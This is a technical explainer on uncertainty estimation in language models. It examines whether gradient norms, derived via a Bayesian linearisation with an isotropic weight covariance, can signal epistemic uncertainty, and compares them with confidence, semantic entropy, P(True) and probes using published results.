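# Can gradient norms or reconstruction error serve as uncertainty signals in language models?

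## What is an uncertainty signal, and how is one tested?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so people who build on these models want an uncertainty signal, a number that rises when an answer deserves less trust. A system can use this signal to withhold a doubtful answer or pass the question to a person.

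Most common uncertainty signals come from a model's output, such as how probable its words were or how well several answers to the same question agree. Researchers have also proposed two signals from inside the model, the gradient norm and reconstruction error. The gradient norm measures how strongly an output would respond to small changes in the model's weights or internal states. Reconstruction error measures how inaccurately a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, reproduces those internal states using a learned dictionary. Both could plausibly indicate uncertainty, but testing whether they do requires some technical tools and a careful definition of "uncertain".

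### Forward and backward through a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state.

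After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state of the latest token into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

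All of that is the forward pass, which doesn't change the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The derivative of an output, such as the probability of the token "Paris", with respect to one weight is the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. If the derivative is 0.2, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the probability by about 0.002. The gradient is the vector of these derivatives for all the weights. A backward pass computes it in one sweep, applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first.

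A gradient-based uncertainty signal measures the gradient without using it to change the weights, as training does. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a gradient of (3, 4) has norm 5. The gradient can be taken with respect to the weights, which gives a vector with one entry per weight, or with respect to a hidden state, which gives a vector with far fewer entries, and the two norms need not behave alike. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) uses the gradient with respect to the weights, and its method needs only one forward and one backward pass through an unmodified model.

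### Wrong, unsure or unfamiliar

An answer is wrong when it does not match the facts. A model is unsure when it spreads its probability over answers that differ in meaning. An input is unfamiliar when it is unlike the text the model was trained on. When the inputs in use generally differ from the training inputs, researchers call this distribution shift.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "confabulation" only for errors that are also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed gives a different answer. For example, the stard10 protein transfers lipids, but when Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat model was asked what it does, one answer said it regulates a cell-signalling pathway and another said it regulates meiotic recombination.

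When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, which is a myth. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions built around misconceptions like this one. It calls the resulting errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are likely under the training data because people write them often. The question is familiar, and a model that has learned the myth can repeat it with high probability on every sample. A detector of unfamiliar inputs or of model uncertainty would therefore miss this error even when working correctly.

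Lin and colleagues contrast the myth with an arithmetic error. Asked to multiply 1241 by 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. It had not learned to multiply well, which better training should fix. But better training on the same text makes a model imitate a myth more faithfully, and in their tests the largest models of 2021 were generally the least truthful.

The targets can also differ when the model's answer is right. A model can correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. It can also be right while unsure. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers from that range at random would be right about three times in four, even though it spread its probability as evenly as possible.

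Most published tests concern only wrong answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in language models and found that 146 tested for correctness. Three tested for defects in the question itself, a category that in the survey includes unfamiliar, ambiguous and unanswerable inputs. A method may therefore be justified as a way to detect missing knowledge but tested on whether it detects wrong answers, and an argument is needed to connect the two.

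### Missing knowledge and open questions

Theorists also divide uncertainty by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. For example, a model may not know where a minor nineteenth-century mayor was born, but a few more documents would settle the question. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from a question that allows several answers, as in the composite integer example, and no amount of data removes it.

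The usual formal account is Bayesian. Instead of one trained model, imagine all the settings of the weights $\theta$ that remain plausible given the training data. Entropy, written $H$, measures how widely a distribution spreads; it is zero when one outcome has all the probability. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the total splits into two parts:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

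The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average spread within each plausible model. The second is the epistemic part, how much the plausible models disagree.

A single model's output probabilities cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose there are two plausible models. If each gives answers A and B even odds, their average is 50/50 and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model is certain of A and the other of B, the average is also 50/50, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. A language model comes with one set of weights, and training many copies costs too much, so anyone who wants to measure the epistemic part has to approximate it. The gradient norm is one candidate approximation.

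Epistemic uncertainty is easy to confuse with the targets above. Researchers often test an epistemic measure by checking whether it flags unfamiliar inputs. Grünefeld and colleagues don't use this test because the Bayesian quantity depends on which models remain plausible, and those models may still agree on inputs far from the training data. Epistemic uncertainty also doesn't imply that an answer is wrong, and its absence doesn't imply that the answer is right. Models that all learned from the same web pages claiming that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis would probably agree on that false claim. The line between epistemic and irreducible uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Liang and colleagues note that two classes that overlap on one measured feature may separate when a second is measured, in which case the uncertainty that looked irreducible was due to missing information.

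### Scoring a signal

Suppose a model answers five questions and a signal gives each answer a score, with higher scores meant to indicate less trustworthy answers. The two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three right answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing every wrong answer with every right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the signal orders 5/6 of the pairs correctly, or about 0.83.

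That fraction is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every wrong answer above every right one give 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all five by a thousand would leave it at 0.83. This suits gradient norms and reconstruction errors, which are lengths with no natural scale. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the signal carries information but ranks the answers in the wrong direction. Reversing the scores easily fixes this if the direction is consistent, but the direction can change. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning on and off, using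 the same weights. A higher probability for the answer predicted that it was right when reasoning was off, but that it was wrong when reasoning was on.

A high AUROC can also make a signal look more useful than it is when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a signal with an AUROC of about 0.9 might, at some threshold, flag 16 of the wrong answers and 147 of the 980 right ones. About nine in ten of the flagged answers would then be correct.

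Calibration is separate from the ability to rank answers, which AUROC measures. A calibrated score can be read as a probability, so about 70% of the answers it marks as 70% likely to be right are right. Kadavath and colleagues describe AUROC as "indifferent to calibration", and a signal can also be calibrated without being able to rank answers. If a model is right 60% of the time, a signal that gives every answer 60% has no calibration error but cannot rank them. Miscalibration is sometimes only a matter of scale. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but that a single adjustment to the spread of their probabilities, the same for every test, largely fixed this. A raw gradient norm is not a probability, so it cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated until somebody fits a curve that maps norms to error rates.

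To use a score, an operator sets a threshold and withholds every answer above it. With the five answers from before, the results run like this:

| Scores withheld | Answers given | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Accuracy dips in the third row because the right answer in the one badly ordered pair is discarded before the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues average this accuracy over many thresholds and report the average alongside AUROC, as a measure of what users would notice.

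Althoubi argues that researchers should judge signals by the decisions they improve. He had models answer each question eight times and used confidence signals to weight the votes, testing 280 combinations of method, model and test set. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, no combination beat a plain majority vote. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, so the signals had little chance to improve the result, however high their AUROC.

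### The usual methods

Any new signal competes with four established ones.

Confidence is the probability the model gives to the tokens it produces. It requires no extra computation. Some researchers use the probability of the answer's first token. Others use the geometric mean over all tokens, because a plain product shrinks as answers get longer. For the three-token answer above, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. Confidence mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording, so a model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" can have low confidence even though both answers mean the same thing.

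Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about an answer's meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers, group those that mean the same, add up the probabilities within each group, and take the entropy over groups. Two answers share a group if a second, smaller model classifies each as implying the other. In their illustration, the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when the three are counted separately and 0.33 when the first two are merged. Over 30 pairings of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.79 for this method, against 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The drawback is that the method requires sampling several answers per question, ten in their tests.

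Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when it is shown its own answer and given the options "True" and "False". It works better when the prompt also contains other sampled answers for comparison. Solved examples in the prompt also help, but they improve calibration much more than ranking.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict a label such as "this answer is wrong". It needs one forward pass and no sampling, but it requires labelled examples for training and may fail on questions unlike them. Because a probe uses the same model internals that gradients and reconstruction errors are computed from, it is the most important baseline to compare them with.

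### Confident errors

Confidence, semantic entropy and P(True) all depend on what the model outputs, and a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because training and common benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to make overconfidence worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on about 22,000 factual questions before and after post-training. Wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more became 10 to 35 times as common. In Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768, while right answers at that level of confidence rose from 1,885 to 5,140. The share of that model's confident answers that were wrong therefore rose from about 3% to about 26%.

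Resampling does not reliably expose confident errors. Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question that a post-trained model had confidently answered wrong, and 68.4% of the errors repeated the same false name. They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones. Farquhar and colleagues obtained 0.79, although their models were also post-trained. The 0.51 comes from a test built around confident errors, so it is probably safer to read it as a result about those errors than about assistants in general.

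*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the same problem more cleanly. It tested detectors separately on errors that a model repeated with the same meaning in all 15 samples and on errors that varied. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones. Confidence scored 0.82 and 0.63, and probes also did worse on the repeated errors, but by a smaller margin. Across nine model sizes, varying errors became rarer as models grew, while repeated errors held steady or rose slightly.

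Stronger models fit that trend. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested frontier models, including GPT-5, on law-school admission tests. They missed few questions, and when they missed one, they typically chose the same wrong option all five times. Althoubi also found, in all ten of his comparisons, that two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was switched on.

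A model can also be confidently wrong on questions it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model answered correctly every time and placed a harmless preamble before them, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those errors had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The output probabilities did not reveal these errors, even though the model evidently contained the correct answers.

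This is why researchers also look for uncertainty signals inside the model. Liang and colleagues argue that a hidden state contains all the information in the output probabilities and may contain more, because the model computes the probabilities from the hidden state and discards some information in that step, including the hidden state vector's length. In their experiments, the extra information helped little overall and was most useful for confident errors.

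Huang and colleagues applied the model's final matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers in Mistral-7B to see which token each layer would have predicted. Confident wrong answers and confident right ones followed overlapping paths through the middle of the network, and both settled only in about the last 15% of the layers. They conclude that the model's internal states provide no early sign that a confident answer is wrong. But their method converts each hidden state into scores over the vocabulary before comparing them, so it would miss any difference lost in that conversion.

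## Why might the size of a gradient reflect uncertainty?

Training changes a model's weights most where its predictions are worst. Lee and AlRegib (2020) used this idea to build an uncertainty signal for image classifiers in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. They reasoned that a trained network has already adapted to inputs like its training data, so an input that would still require a large update, as measured by the gradient norm, is probably unfamiliar.

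A large gradient norm can come from a familiar question that has no settled answer, so linking the norm to missing knowledge takes a more careful argument than this intuition. Suppose a question appears often in the training data, half the time with the answer "yes" and half the time with "no". A well-trained model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Either answer alone would still produce a large update, but the two updates point in opposite directions and cancel. Training drives the average gradient towards zero, but individual examples can still have large gradients.

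### From uncertain weights to a gradient norm

Grünefeld and colleagues start from the Bayesian picture of many plausible models, but they measure spread by variance instead of entropy. Take one answer $c$, let $y_c$ be 1 if the answer is $c$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to $c$. The total variance again has an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

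$$\mathrm{Var}[y_c \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_\theta[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta[p]$$

The epistemic part, on the right, is the amount by which $p$ varies across plausible models.

Only one model is available, with trained weights $\theta^*$. Close to $\theta^*$, the probability changes almost linearly as the weights change:

$$p(\theta) \approx p(\theta^*) + g^\top(\theta - \theta^*)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the probability with respect to the weights. The first term on the right is a constant, so all the variation comes from the second, and the variance of a linear function has a standard form:

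$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p] \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weights, which describes how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties of each pair of weights are related. For a model with a billion weights it has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to compute or store. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore assume that $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, which treats every weight as equally uncertain and independent of the others. The expression then becomes $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is the same for every input, dropping it leaves the squared gradient norm and doesn't change how inputs are ranked.

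For example, suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of an answer's probability is (0.3, 0.4), and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of the probability is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so its standard deviation is 0.05. If the trained model gives the answer a probability of 0.7, most plausible models give it between 0.6 and 0.8.

For the aleatoric part, they use $p(1-p)$ from the trained model. A first-order expansion of $p(1-p)$ has a correction term, which vanishes if the trained weights are the average of the plausible ones. But the exact relation, with $\bar p$ for the average probability across plausible models, is

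$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(1-p)] = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[p]$$

The method assumes that the trained model's probability $p$ equals $\bar p$, so $p(1-p)$ is the total variance, including the epistemic part. If two models are equally plausible, and one is certain of A and the other of B, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 although the aleatoric part is zero. The error in using $p(1-p)$ for the aleatoric part is negligible when plausible models nearly agree, but it grows with the epistemic part.

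The formula also depends only on the probability of one answer, not on how the rest is distributed. If a model spreads its probability evenly over twenty names, the one it picks has a probability of 0.05, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475. An answer with a probability of 0.95 gets the same value.

For an answer of $T$ tokens, Grünefeld and colleagues apply the derivation to the average of the token probabilities, because their product shrinks with length. The gradient of that average is the average of the token gradients $g_t$, and its squared norm is

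$$\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\Big(\sum_t \lVert g_t\rVert^2 + \sum_{t\neq s} g_t^\top g_s\Big)$$

The second sum depends on whether different tokens rely on the same weights. For two tokens whose gradients both have norm 1, the result is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposed. If the gradients of an answer with many tokens, $T$, are mostly unrelated, the score falls roughly as $1/T$, which is one way that length can distort the score. The aleatoric score for an answer is the average of $p(1-p)$ over its tokens.

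### Treating every weight as equally uncertain

The covariance matrix brings the coverage of the training data into the formula, so replacing it with the identity could discard information the method relies on. Suppose the training data leaves one weight with a variance of 0.01 and another with a variance of 1. If one input has the gradient (0.5, 0) and another has (0, 0.5), their epistemic variances are 0.0025 and 0.25, a hundredfold difference, even though both have a squared gradient norm of 0.25.

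Grünefeld and colleagues argue that the realistic alternatives to the identity matrix are worse. Developers rarely release their training data, so anyone who estimates a covariance matrix has to use substitute text. The weights that this text exercises then appear well determined, whether or not the original data determined them. They demonstrated this with a small classifier trained on points arranged in concentric rings, estimating the covariance first from only the top half of the points and then from only the bottom half. Because the problem is symmetrical, average uncertainty should be about the same in both halves. The ratio of average uncertainty in the top half to that in the bottom half was 1.06 with the identity, 0.05 with the top-half estimate and 19.10 with the bottom-half estimate.

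They repeated the test with DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained to sort online discussion posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection into 20 categories. As the reference, they used a covariance estimated from posts in four broad areas combined. The identity matrix ranked test posts almost as the reference did, with a rank correlation of 0.979, where 1 means the same order. Estimates from a single area had correlations between 0.920 and 0.962. The single-area estimates also distorted uncertainty unevenly across areas. For example, the estimate from computing posts understated uncertainty on computing posts by a factor of nearly seven compared with posts on politics and religion. The identity matrix's distortion stayed within a factor of about 1.7 across the four areas.

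This is weaker support than the 0.979 suggests. The test covered only the final layer, which has 15,380 weights. All of the rankings also used the same gradients, and even the worst covariance reached 0.920, so most of the agreement probably came from the gradients. Three of the ten estimates that combined two or three areas were less distorted than the identity, although a user without the training data couldn't know which ones.

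Another defence is that in large models, the covariance of the weights looks like a multiple of the identity in most directions. The covariance is roughly the inverse of the loss's curvature, because data that make the loss rise sharply when a weight moves also determine that weight more precisely. Before inverting the curvature, practitioners add a constant to it, which keeps the calculation stable and represents the usual training penalty on large weights. In large networks, the curvature is high in a few directions and close to zero in nearly all the others, so most directions get nearly the same variance. With an added constant of 1, for example, a direction with curvature 1,000 gets a variance of about 0.001, while directions with curvature 0.001 and 0.00001 both get almost exactly 1.

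But the exceptional directions, where curvature is high, may be the ones that matter. The Fisher information, a standard approximation to the curvature, averages products of gradients over the training data, so the gradients of familiar inputs tend to point in high-curvature directions. For a familiar input, the true covariance would shrink the uncertainty estimate sharply, while the identity leaves it at full size. Grünefeld and colleagues object that errors in a substitute covariance count most for the weights a prediction relies on. By their own equations, this is also true of the identity's errors.

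Researchers have already replaced the covariance with the identity when tracing predictions back to training examples, pruning datasets and flagging unfamiliar images, often with no loss of performance. These results are useful evidence about those tasks, but none of the tasks requires the resulting score to equal an epistemic variance.

Wang and Ji, in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, derive a similar signal by adding small random noise, equally strong on every weight, to the trained model to imitate the set of plausible models. They prove that the average change in the output is at most a constant times an expected gradient norm, which averages the gradient norms of the classes' log-probabilities, weighted by each class's probability. They justify the noise with a theorem that, with unlimited training data, the plausible weights form a narrow Gaussian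 cloud around the trained ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the cloud is equally wide in every direction, as the noise is, and their bound on the error includes a term for this mismatch. They also say that the approximation is good when the number of training examples far exceeds the square of the number of weights, which for a billion weights would mean more than $10^{18}$ examples. And since the gradient norm gives only an upper bound, it can be large when the uncertainty is small.

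### Checks against sampled weights

On very small networks, researchers can measure epistemic variance directly. Grünefeld and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to draw many plausible settings of the weights, recorded how much the predictions varied across the draws, and compared this variance with the squared gradient norm. Across six classification problems with two-dimensional inputs, the rank correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 and was highest where a simple model suited the problem.

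The 0.44 came from a two-class version of the rings. Replacing the identity with a covariance estimated from the curvature raised it only to 0.46, so the identity assumption was not the main problem there. The more likely problem is that both estimates rely on a first-order expansion around a single setting of the weights. The identity assumption did matter when a network had to predict a number instead of a category. On a curved function, the squared gradient norm reached a rank correlation of 0.81, while the curvature-based estimate reached 0.97.

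If the argument about large networks is right, agreement should improve with size. On the rings problem, the rank correlation was 0.97 for a model with 12 weights, fell to a low of 0.66 at about 17,000 weights, and rose to 0.87 at about a million. Grünefeld and colleagues explain the dip by the shape of the cloud of plausible weights, which is nearly round for a tiny model and becomes nearly round again for a very large one because so many directions are unconstrained.

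To test larger models, they switched to a reference that takes less computation, variational inference, which fits a separate Gaussian to every weight. The rank correlation with this reference was at least 0.96 at every size, up to 67 million weights. But the reference treats the weights as independent, which is part of the assumption being tested. The ordinary correlation, which compares the values as well as their order, fell to 0.64, rose to 0.79, and then fell to 0.70 for the largest model. The language models they tested later have a billion weights or more, so the case for the identity at that scale depends on extrapolating from a trend that isn't consistently upward.

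### Three gradients of one prediction

A model with a single layer shows what a gradient norm responds to, and how much depends on the choice of gradient. In logistic regression, the model multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight vector $w$ and squashes the result into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$. Suppose that $x$ has length 2, and consider three quantities whose gradient with respect to $w$ researchers have used in some form:

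- The probability $p$ has the gradient $p(1-p)\,x$. This is the choice of Grünefeld and colleagues, who square the norm.
- The loss for the predicted class, $-\log p$, has the gradient $-(1-p)\,x$. It is the update that training would make if the model's own answer were the right one.
- The divergence of the output from a uniform one, which is zero when both classes have probability 0.5, has the gradient $(p-\tfrac12)\,x$.

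| Probability of predicted class | Squared norm, gradient of $p$ | Norm, gradient of the loss | Norm, gradient of the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

As the model becomes more confident, the first two scores fall and the third rises. A large gradient therefore indicates uncertainty in one method and confidence in another. The first two scores can also disagree with each other. If sampling produces the less likely class, which has a probability of 0.01, the loss gradient has a norm of 1.98, the largest so far, while the gradient of the probability has a norm of only about 0.02.

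All three norms are the length of $x$ times a number that depends only on $p$. If two inputs have the same probability but one is twice as long, its norms are twice as large and its squared norms are four times as large. In this model, the aleatoric estimate is $p(1-p)$, and the epistemic estimate is the square of the aleatoric estimate times the squared length of the input. For inputs of equal length, the two estimates give the same ranking, so the gradient adds no information.

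Some papers use "gradient" in a different sense. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) includes a "mean probability gradient" among the features of its hallucination detector. This is the average size of the change in the model's top probability from one token to the next. If the top probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the value is 0.35. It summarizes the model's confidence and requires no derivatives.

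### Feature size and output error

The same factorisation holds inside large networks. A linear layer multiplies an incoming activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies $h_j$ and adds the result to the layer's $i$-th output, so its derivative is $\delta_i h_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the derivative of the final quantity with respect to that output. The vector $\delta$ is the backpropagated error. For one token, the gradient is the table of all these products, known as an outer product, and its norm splits into two lengths:

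$$\lVert \delta h^\top \rVert = \lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert$$

If $\delta$ is (0.3, 0.4) and $h$ is (1, 2, 2), their lengths are 0.5 and 3, and the gradient norm is the product, 1.5. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) describes how to use this product to get the norm for every training example without computing each gradient separately.

The best-known gradient score for unfamiliar inputs, GradNorm, is a product of this kind. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, designed it for image classifiers. It takes the gradient of the divergence from a uniform output with respect to the last layer's weights and adds up the absolute values of the entries, an alternative to the usual norm. For $C$ classes with probabilities $p_k$, the score is

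$$S = \frac{1}{C}\Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_k |1 - C p_k|\Big)$$

The first bracket is the size of the features entering the last layer, and the second is how far the output is from uniform. Both tend to be larger for familiar images, so a low score marks an image as unfamiliar.

Huang, Geng and Li tested GradNorm on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using images from four other collections as the unfamiliar ones. GradNorm separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.86, against 0.83 for the best existing method. Feature size alone scored 0.75 and the output term alone 0.82. GradNorm is larger for familiar images, but when they tried the gradient of the loss for the predicted class, its norm was smaller for familiar images, as in the logistic example, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

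Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that the factorisation weakens the case for gradients, because the network computes both factors on the forward pass and they can be multiplied without a backward pass. They compared seven gradient scores with two measures of the output distribution on three collections of small images. The output measures had the highest average AUROCs, 0.935 and 0.933, and the best gradient score reached 0.926. I would treat this as a tie, since the averages cover only six pairs of datasets and the results varied a good deal between pairs. On ImageNet, multiplying feature size by a different output measure gave 0.879, compared with 0.864 for GradNorm. Combining feature and output information helped on this harder task, but it did not require the gradient.

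Feature size is another problem for methods that treat a large gradient norm as a sign of uncertainty. In the ImageNet experiments, familiar images tended to have larger features. This helps GradNorm, where a high score is supposed to mean familiarity, but hurts any score that is supposed to be lower on familiar inputs. Igoe and colleagues proposed one such score, ExGrad, which averages the gradient norm of each class's log-probability, weighted by the class's probability. In the last layer, it equals feature size times the sum of $p_k(1-p_k)$, up to a constant, so greater familiarity raises the first factor and lowers the second. ExGrad was the best gradient score on the small images but fell to 0.69 on ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues suspect that the much larger number of classes caused the drop. The conflict between the two factors may also have contributed.

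### Many layers and many tokens

Grünefeld and colleagues compute their score over all the weights of a language model, so it is not literally feature size times an output term. How much the objection still applies depends on what the other layers and tokens contribute to the score.

With one token, the squared norm of the full gradient is a sum over layers of $\lVert\delta_l\rVert^2\lVert h_l\rVert^2$. Backpropagation computes the errors $\delta_l$ by passing the output error backwards, and each layer stretches or shrinks it by a factor that depends on the input. When the output error is close to zero, as it is for a very confident prediction, every layer's gradient tends to be small. Any information in the gradient norm beyond feature sizes and the output distribution comes from those stretching factors, which measure how strongly the later layers amplify a small change.

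*Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018), a paper about choosing which examples to train on, suggests that this extra information is slight. It argues that common ways of initialising weights and normalising activations keep the stretching factors similar across examples, so the final layer captures most of the variation in the gradient norm. The argument concerns simple feedforward networks and partly rests on conjecture. The rule that doubling the input doubles the norm doesn't carry over to most language models, because they rescale the hidden state to a roughly standard length before each block and before the final matrix. Its length therefore largely drops out of the gradients of the matrices that follow. In the layers before a rescaling step, a longer hidden state makes the gradient smaller, because the same small change alters the direction of a long vector less.

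Several tokens break the factorisation more thoroughly. A layer uses the same weights at every position, so its gradient is a sum of outer products, one per position, and the squared norm is

$$\Big\lVert\sum_t \delta_t h_t^\top\Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{t,s}(\delta_t\cdot\delta_s)(h_t\cdot h_s)$$

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) used an identity of this kind to save memory when training on private text. If two positions have the same activation, their contributions to the gradient reinforce each other when their errors agree and cancel when their errors are opposed. This happens even when the answer is a single token, because every prompt token can influence the answer through attention, and the error travels back to all of them. The final hidden state and the output probabilities alone therefore don't determine the size of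 the gradient.

The full gradient norm can therefore hold information that a last-layer score can't, but in image models that information has mostly not been useful. Huang, Geng and Li got an AUROC of 0.86 from the gradients of the last layer, 0.81 from all layers and 0.76 from the earliest block alone. In tests by Igoe and colleagues, ExGrad scored 0.926 with all layers and 0.925 with the last. Wang and Ji also favored later layers, giving them exponentially more weight in their score.

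Igoe and colleagues also tested more directly Lee and AlRegib's intuition that large gradients reveal a need for new features. A network could fit one strange image by adjusting its output on that image alone, without learning new features. So the researchers added one training image per class to the loss, which meant that an update also had to fit the familiar images. If the intuition were right, gradients from the whole network should then have scored higher than those from the last layer, but they scored 0.79 and the last layer's scored 0.93.

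All of these experiments tested how well unfamiliar inputs could be detected with image classifiers, and a language model answering questions may behave differently. The fair test is whether the full norm improves on $p(1-p)$, which takes only a forward pass to compute. Grünefeld and colleagues found a slight improvement on one set of questions and no reliable improvement on another.

### The same model with different weights

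A network with two weights in a row outputs $w_2 w_1 x$. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every $x$. At $x = 1$, the gradient of the output with respect to $(w_1, w_2)$ is $(w_2, w_1)$, and its norm is about 1.4 for the first pair of weights and about 10 for the second. The two networks compute the same function and make the same mistakes, but their gradient norms differ by a factor of about seven.

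*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling the weights can change the gradients without changing the function in any network built from rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ preserves the function, but multiplies the two layers' gradients by $1/\alpha$ and $\alpha$ respectively. Transformers can be rescaled in a similar way. In each attention head, one matrix produces queries and another produces keys, and only the products of queries with keys affect the output. Scaling up the query matrix and scaling down the key matrix by the same factor therefore leaves the output unchanged, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that this is still possible with layer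 normalisation.

Rescaling can change the order of inputs by gradient norm, and so can change AUROC, which would stay the same if every norm were multiplied by the same amount. Suppose the query matrix contributes 4 to input A's squared norm and the key matrix contributes 1, while each contributes 2 to input B's. A's total is 5 and B's is 4. Doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix divides the query contributions by four and multiplies the key contributions by four. A's total is still 5, but B's is now 8.5.

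Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, measured how rescaling changes gradient norms in real transformers. One test looked at a technique from private training that shrinks an example's gradient if its norm exceeds a threshold, much as an operator might flag answers with large norms. With the threshold at the original median, rescaling moved a median of 20.8% of examples across it, though the models' predictions stayed the same. Part of that shift came from a general rise in the norms, so the figure overstates how much the ranking of examples changed. Kim also proves that rescaling can put a model's heads in any order of gradient norm, but this doesn't imply that it can put inputs in any order.

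In Bayesian terms, the problem is the assumption that $\Sigma$ is the identity. Rescaling the weights also rescales their covariance, and the two changes cancel in $g^\top\Sigma g$. If the weights (1, 1) each have a variance of 1, the epistemic variance of the output is 1 + 1 = 2. After rescaling to (10, 0.1), the variances become 100 and 0.01, the gradient is (0.1, 10), and the sum is again 2. Setting $\Sigma$ to the identity in both cases gives 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second. The assumption that all weights are equally uncertain can hold for at most one of these versions, and we cannot tell which from the model's behaviour.

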